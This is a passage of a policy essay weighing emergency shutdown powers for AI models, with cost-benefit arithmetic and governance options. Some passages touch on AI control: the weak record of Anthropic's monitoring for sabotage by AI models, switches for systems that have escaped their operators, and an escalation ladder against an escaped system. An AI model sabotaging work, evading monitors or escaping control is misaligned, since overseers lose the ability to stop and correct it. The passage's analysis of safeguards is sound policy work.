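*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported a week before the rejection that ministers were exploring narrower powers, which would restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would work on reporting AI incidents and near misses, and on responding to emergencies involving agents, which could develop faster than the emergencies the government is used to.

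The government also added its own AI clause to the bill that month. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith, who opposes the clause, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise companies that don't comply. If Britain can enforce these powers against foreign developers, it could perhaps enforce a shutdown order too, though a company that accepts an inspection to keep its British customers may still refuse to switch off a model it sells worldwide.

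Peers defeated the government twice on the bill in October. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the votes concerned regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers, not a shutdown power. If the main difficulty is that models remain available elsewhere, Britain needs agreement with other countries. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Agreement on that principle wouldn't by itself commit any country to stopping a model that is doing what a criminal has asked.

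## The arguments for and against a hard stop

Few people dispute that a developer should be able to switch off its own hosted model. People disagree about how much harm a shutdown would prevent, how much it would hurt innocent customers, and who should be able to order one. Lawmakers and campaigners developed many of the arguments with loss of control in mind, and some of those arguments are weaker when applied to misuse.

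### The case for a stop

Supporters of a hard stop often begin with irreversible harm. If officials halt a model by mistake, the company can restart it later, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to develop than to defend against, so society can't count on limiting the damage afterwards.

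An attacker who has saved a full set of instructions may no longer need the model by the time anyone shuts it down. An outage can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies because a hospital's software stopped working. The fact that some harm is permanent is therefore a better argument for preventing the first dangerous answer than for a later shutdown. The argument for a shutdown is stronger when the attacker still needs the model's help, for example when their agent is partway through an intrusion or when a novice can't get an experiment to work.

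Attacks may also move faster than officials do. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the Hugging Face break-in and three incidents involving Claude models as "warning shots". It says OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Four days is enough time for officials to meet, though, and a faster switch would have made no difference until somebody noticed the problem. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The argument from speed is much stronger for an agent that can do its damage in minutes, because people then have to decide in advance when to stop it.

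Supporters of a hard stop want a backstop because safeguards sometimes fail. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington non-profit, told Computer Weekly that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that causes serious harm. However, a backstop adds little if it fails on the same occasions as the safeguard. If a classifier misses 5% of serious attacks and a stop independently fails to act on 20%, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if the classifier's score also triggers the stop, the stop never acts on the attacks the classifier misses, and the full 5% get through. A useful trigger therefore needs other evidence, such as reports from victims, the police or other companies.

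A reliable stop might even let developers release more. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. A company that can quickly withdraw a hosted model takes less risk in releasing it, at least where an attacker would need the model for days. This argument doesn't justify publishing a model's weights, because a stop wouldn't work on downloaded copies. A stop also does little to reduce the risk of biological misuse, where a few saved answers may be enough.

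A company might treat a hard stop as a reason to spend less on safeguards, then find in an emergency that the stop doesn't work. Drills help, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Twenty successful drills in a row are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14%.

Barnett and Scher distinguish being able to halt frontier AI from deciding to halt it. They favour an eventual international halt, but argue that even people who doubt their reasons should want governments to be able to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, since this would also help against terrorism. Malo Bourgon, who leads the institute where they work, made the same distinction when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off-switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development (testimony published by openparliament.ca). Researchers at LawAI, a legal research institute,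 argue that governments can't wait until very powerful AI exists to build the institutions to govern it, because building them takes years.

This argument seems right about preparation, which is much less disruptive than an outage. It is less convincing as a reason to give officials the power now, because an existing power is easier to use, including for purposes its designers didn't intend.

### Whether attackers would go elsewhere

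Many opponents think a stop would achieve little because other models would remain available. Krikorian made this argument against the June 2026 outage in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which has long championed open-source software. He pointed out that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. In the week of the order, Chinese developers released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. Krikorian accepted that their release didn't prove they matched Mythos, and that a stop could still add friction and gain time.

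A hard stop may delay attackers long enough for defenders to repair flaws. In the best-documented cases, attackers used commercial services when they could have used open models, so some evidently value convenience or better performance. The objection that attackers will switch to another model is much stronger when a rival service is just as capable and just as easy to bypass, because the delay may then last only as long as it takes to open an account.

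Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, objects more broadly that a switch assumes a central point of control, which AI lacks because people copy and alter model weights. This is a good reason not to rely on a stop for open-weight models, but it is mostly untrue of hosted models, as Anthropic showed in June when it withdrew two of them worldwide within hours.

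### Harm from the stop itself

A stop affects everyone who uses the model. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that one could disrupt daily work around the world and tells organisations to plan for it. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), written by lawyers and technologists, argues that mandatory switches would create new dangers for critical infrastructure and favours rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

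Supporters can reply that a hospital shouldn't depend on a single model, since an ordinary fault or a cyberattack could also take it offline. A hospital with a tested fallback would lose much less in a deliberate stop. But a fallback that works for one hospital may not work for thousands at once. If a popular model went down, its rivals might not have enough spare chips to serve all its customers that day. Whoever orders the stop should know this beforehand, and might keep the model running for essential services while cutting off everyone else.

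A hard stop also takes a tool away from defenders against cyberattacks. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team used Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs and fixed them in a single release. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and developers had patched 97 of those flaws.

These figures only partly support Krikorian's argument. Developers had patched 6% of the reported flaws, which left about 1,500 to work on, so a few weeks without new discoveries would have done them little harm. Krikorian seems to accept this when he calls the capacity to sort and repair flaws the scarce resource. Losing the model would matter more if developers were using it to write the repairs, or if they needed it during an attack to understand what the intruder was doing.

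An attacker might also use the switch. An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, describes a mandatory switch as a backdoor that criminals and hostile states would try to exploit. The Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, was an encryption device with built-in government access, and a researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year. The article also argues that foreign governments won't want American AI agents if American companies must be able to turn them off remotely.

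The history fits the argument imperfectly. The 1994 flaw mainly let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access to it, so it is better evidence that people will evade a control than that outsiders will seize it. The provider of a hosted model can already turn it off, so a rule that officials must telephone the company and prove who they are adds no new way into its computers, whereas a remote control in a government office, or in millions of chips, would add one.

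Attackers may find it easier to provoke a hard stop than to take control of the shutdown mechanism. An extortionist could threaten to publish a jailbreak just before a busy trading day, or a foreign state could fake evidence of an attack so that officials shut down a model its targets use for defence. Automatic triggers are especially vulnerable because anyone who learns the condition can try to meet it. Narrower stops, such as suspending a single account, give attackers less reason to try.

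### Political abuse

A government could also use a stop to punish a company it dislikes. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers this danger in the case of Fable 5 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thinks the government had at least a plausible legal basis for its order, but he calls the order standardless. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the decision as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. According to TechRound, a federal judge had found in the earlier dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company that the government was probably retaliating unlawfully for protected speech.

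This shows how hard it is to tell a justified stop from a vindictive one when officials publish neither a threshold nor their reasons, but it doesn't prove that politics caused the June order. Krikorian argues that the power to shut off the model needed governing, rather than the model itself. He wants the law to require officials to publish a threshold and their reasons, and to provide a way to contest the decision and independent checks on it.

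Supporters of a shutdown law can cite the same episode. The government had no dedicated shutdown power in June and used a different power instead, so refusing to pass a law doesn't prevent abuse. A law could at least require officials to treat equally dangerous models alike, which would make favouritism harder. It would also make a stop more effective, because halting only one of several similar models leaves attackers with the others.

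### A decision rule

Most of these arguments concern how much a stop would prevent or how much it would cost, and a simple rule can combine them. A stop pays when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of serious harm if nobody stops the model, r is the share of that harm the stop would prevent, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the outage. The table shows how likely an attack must be for the stop to be worthwhile, assuming the attack would cause $10 billion in damage and the outage would cost $200 million.

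| Share of the harm the stop prevents (r) | Chance of harm needed to justify it (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | more than about 2% |
| 0.5 | more than 4% |
| 0.2 | more than 10% |
| 0.02 | never worthwhile, even if the attack is certain |

The figures are hypothetical, but they show that two people who agree about the danger and the cost can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about r, the share of the harm that the stop prevents. At a 5% chance of attack, the stop is clearly worthwhile if it prevents 90% of the harm, and clearly not if it prevents 20%.

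Substitutes matter so much because they largely determine r. Roughly,

r = f × (1 − s)

where f is the share of the harm for which the attacker still needs a model, and s is the share of that part which they could do anyway with the next-best model they can get. If the attacker still needs a model for everything and the next-best one would let them do only 10% of the harm, r is 0.9. If it would let them do 80%, r is 0.2. Saved answers lower f in the same way. If half of the harm no longer depends on any model, an r of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and the chance of attack has to exceed about 4.4%.

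Substitutes also reduce the cost of an outage, since legitimate customers can switch too. But they tend to help attackers more. An attacker can try a new model within minutes, without anyone's approval. A hospital may have to sign a contract, check that the model protects patients' data and test it with its own software. If good alternatives halve the cost of the outage to $100 million but lower r from 0.9 to 0.2, the stop is justified only if the chance of attack is at least 5%, more than twice the threshold without them.

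When two models are equally useful to an attacker, stopping either one alone may achieve almost nothing. Stopping both could prevent most of the harm, but it would probably cause more than twice as much disruption to customers as stopping one, because they would have no good alternative. A stop may therefore be worthwhile only if companies or governments act together, which takes time they may not have.

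Officials never know for certain that an emergency is real, and false alarms lower p, the probability that it is. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years, and a trigger detects 90% of them but also gives one false alarm a year. About 8% of its alarms would then be real, which justifies a stop in the example if r is 0.9, but not if r is 0.2. With a false alarm every month, only 0.7% of the alarms would be real, and a stop wouldn't be justified in either case. Investigating each alarm before acting raises p, but the delay may lower r.

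### Where the rule breaks down

The expected-value rule works best for losses that are large but recoverable. It treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. This is reasonable for an insurer, or for a government that faces many such risks and can average over them. Nobody can average over human extinction, because there would be no later years in which to make up the loss.

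Assigning a huge value to the loss, L, doesn't solve the problem. If L were $1 quadrillion, several times the world's annual output, a stop that prevented 20% of the harm would be worth its cost once the probability, p, passed one in a million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in a billion for an unprecedented event. Officials who followed the rule would soon have to shut down every model, because someone could describe a conceivable catastrophe involving each one.

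The same arithmetic can count against a stop. The power to halt AI everywhere could help a government make its rule permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe under the definition Bostrom uses in the vulnerable world argument. Barnett and Scher, who strongly favour an international off-switch, still rate the risk of harmful permanent lock-in under their plan as medium, about the same as under today's light regulation. The potential losses are enormous on both sides, so the answer depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, which people can choose to suit the conclusion they already prefer.

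A more practical approach to irreversible harm is to require evidence of a specific route to it, and then to act early in ways that leave later choices open. A short pause does this fairly well. If a ten-day outage costs $200 million, one day might cost $20 million. If pausing for that day would prevent just $2 billion of a $10 billion loss, it is worth the cost once the chance of harm exceeds 1%. Investigators can use the day to find out whether the threat is real, which gives the developer a better basis for deciding whether to restart the model or keep it offline. The pause loses this advantage if officials keep renewing it without learning anything.

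### Who should decide

In October 2026, Klaassen and Frazier complained that proposals for kill switches are vague about who decides, what gets halted and on what grounds. They cited a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can fairly reply that their bill names the official in charge, though that doesn't settle whether the official is the right person. The other two points are harder to answer, because the bill covers everything from one account to a whole model and its triggers fit misuse badly.

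An automatic trigger is the fastest option. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post, proposes a switch that acts by default when a system's integrity is compromised, so nobody has to detect the threat and react. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall about a similar idea, a chip that would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Both designs suit a system that has cut itself off from its operators, but they do little about misuse, because a jailbreak leaves the system intact and does not interrupt the signal.

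Software that looks for the misuse itself would have to be very accurate before anyone let it shut down a popular model. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, to test its monitoring for sabotage by AI models. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Monitoring with that record may be good enough to pause one suspicious job, but a model-wide stop that depended on it would often fail to trigger.

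The developer knows its own systems best and can act without waiting for a court, but it loses money and customers when it stops them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is easy. DW points out that the AI Kill Switch Act would still rely on profit-seeking companies to cooperate. The incentive problem is serious, but a company's reputation and legal liability give it some reason to act, and OpenAI has paused its own training.

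A government agency has less commercial interest in keeping the model online, and it may have intelligence that the company lacks. But it may also be slow, short of technical staff or under political pressure. CyberScoop's article criticizes the American bill for giving the agency in charge far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessments find its risks unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

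Judges are better placed to provide that protection, but few have the expertise to assess a jailbreak within an hour. Colgan and colleagues think that going to court is the realistic way to get a shutdown in the United States when a company refuses to act, though it would take time. Courts are therefore more useful for reviewing a stop than for starting one.

Some people want a new institution to hold the power to order a stop. Mike Litvinenko, founder of the technology company Eximion, told TechRound that developers need their own emergency stop, but formal authority should belong to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, a business executive, trusts neither companies nor governments and wants an independent international authority. An international body could deal with substitution better than one country can, provided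 the countries with the leading models joined. It would probably also be the slowest to set up and the easiest for a powerful member to ignore.

Ryoji Morii, another founder in the TechRound article, points out that if one person or office holds the power, they can abuse it, but if too many share it, nobody may use it in time. A simple model gives some idea of the size of each problem. Suppose that the developer, an agency and an independent panel each approve 5% of unjustified stops and 90% of justified ones in time.

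| Rule | Unjustified stops that go ahead | Justified stops that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can order a stop | 14% | 99.9% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 73% |

If the three parties made mistakes independently, requiring two of them to agree to a stop would prevent nearly all mistaken stops and few justified ones. The real benefit would be smaller because their mistakes wouldn't be independent. All three might rely on the same faulty report, or the agency might pressure the other two.

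The choice can also differ by the kind of stop. Software can end a single reply, and an engineer on duty can suspend an account, because mistakes at that level do little harm and are easy to reverse. For a whole model, two parties could approve a stop of a day or two, with written reasons, and it would end automatically unless someone persuaded a court to extend it. This arrangement would make the largest stops somewhat slower, so it would work poorly against an attack that finished within minutes. It would still limit how long an official could keep a model offline for political reasons.

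### Stops, graded responses and limits on access

Shutting a model down is rarely the only choice. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, they suggest, for example, blocking the customer's internet address, restricting access to the service or disconnecting a chip. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" and that it won't work unless companies decide beforehand how to use it.

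Given these alternatives, a full stop has to be worth its extra cost compared with the next-best response, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose that suspending the attackers' accounts would cost $1 million and prevent 60% of a $10 billion loss, while a full stop would cost $200 million and prevent 90%. Suspension is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above about 0.02%. The full stop would prevent another 30% of the loss for another $199 million, so it is the better choice only if the chance is above about 6.6%.

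That threshold drops quickly if the narrow measure doesn't work. If attackers open new accounts so fast that suspending accounts prevents only 10% of the harm, a full stop is the better choice above about 2.5%. This is the best argument for keeping a hard stop available even in a system that will almost always use something milder.

Colgan and colleagues set out a series of increasingly drastic responses to a system that has escaped control: monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting the electricity. Officials would move to a more drastic step when a milder one had failed, perhaps because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, the system had compromised the developer's controls, or nobody could agree in time that the situation was serious enough.

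Some note that misuse is different because the model has an owner whom officials can order to act. This helps if an honest company hosts the model, but not if the attacker owns the machine it runs on. A ladder of escalating responses can also waste time if people feel bound to try every step in order. When a universal jailbreak for biological weapons is spreading in public, suspending accounts one by one could let many people get answers before the developer reaches a step that works. A good plan would therefore let people skip steps when the evidence is strong.

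Restricting access in advance avoids this race. A developer can limit its most dangerous abilities to vetted customers, or delay a release to give defenders time to prepare, so most attackers never get the first answer. This suits biology better than a hard stop does, and is the only one of the three approaches that helps with open-weight models, provided the developer withholds the weights before anyone has a copy.

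| Approach | When it acts | Who bears most of the cost | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Before misuse | Legitimate users without approval, every day | Harm that needs only a few answers | Vetted accounts can be stolen |
| Graded response | During or after an attempt | Mostly the people flagged, some of them innocent | Known attackers on a hosted service | New accounts and undetected misuse |
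| Hard stop | When milder measures fail | Every user of the model, until it restarts | Widespread bypasses while attackers still need the model | Substitutes, saved answers and collateral harm |

Restricting access may well cost more than an outage, though the cost is less visible. Suppose that limiting a model to vetted customers costs $300 million a year in lost use, while a stop that costs $200 million happens once every two years, or $100 million a year on average. The restriction is the better choice only if it prevents at least $200 million more in expected harm each year than the stop does, which is equivalent to lowering the annual chance of a $10 billion attack by a further two percentage points. Restriction might be the better choice for detailed help with pathogens, which few people need, but probably not for ordinary programming help, which millions of people use every day.

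Restrictions can also be unfair, because whoever approves customers decides which researchers and companies get the best tools. A small hospital or a university in a poor country may find it harder to qualify than a large American company, even if it needs the help more. Developers can reduce this problem by restricting only the dangerous abilities and leaving the rest of the model open. But determined users will get around a narrower restriction more often, so developers will need the other two approaches more.
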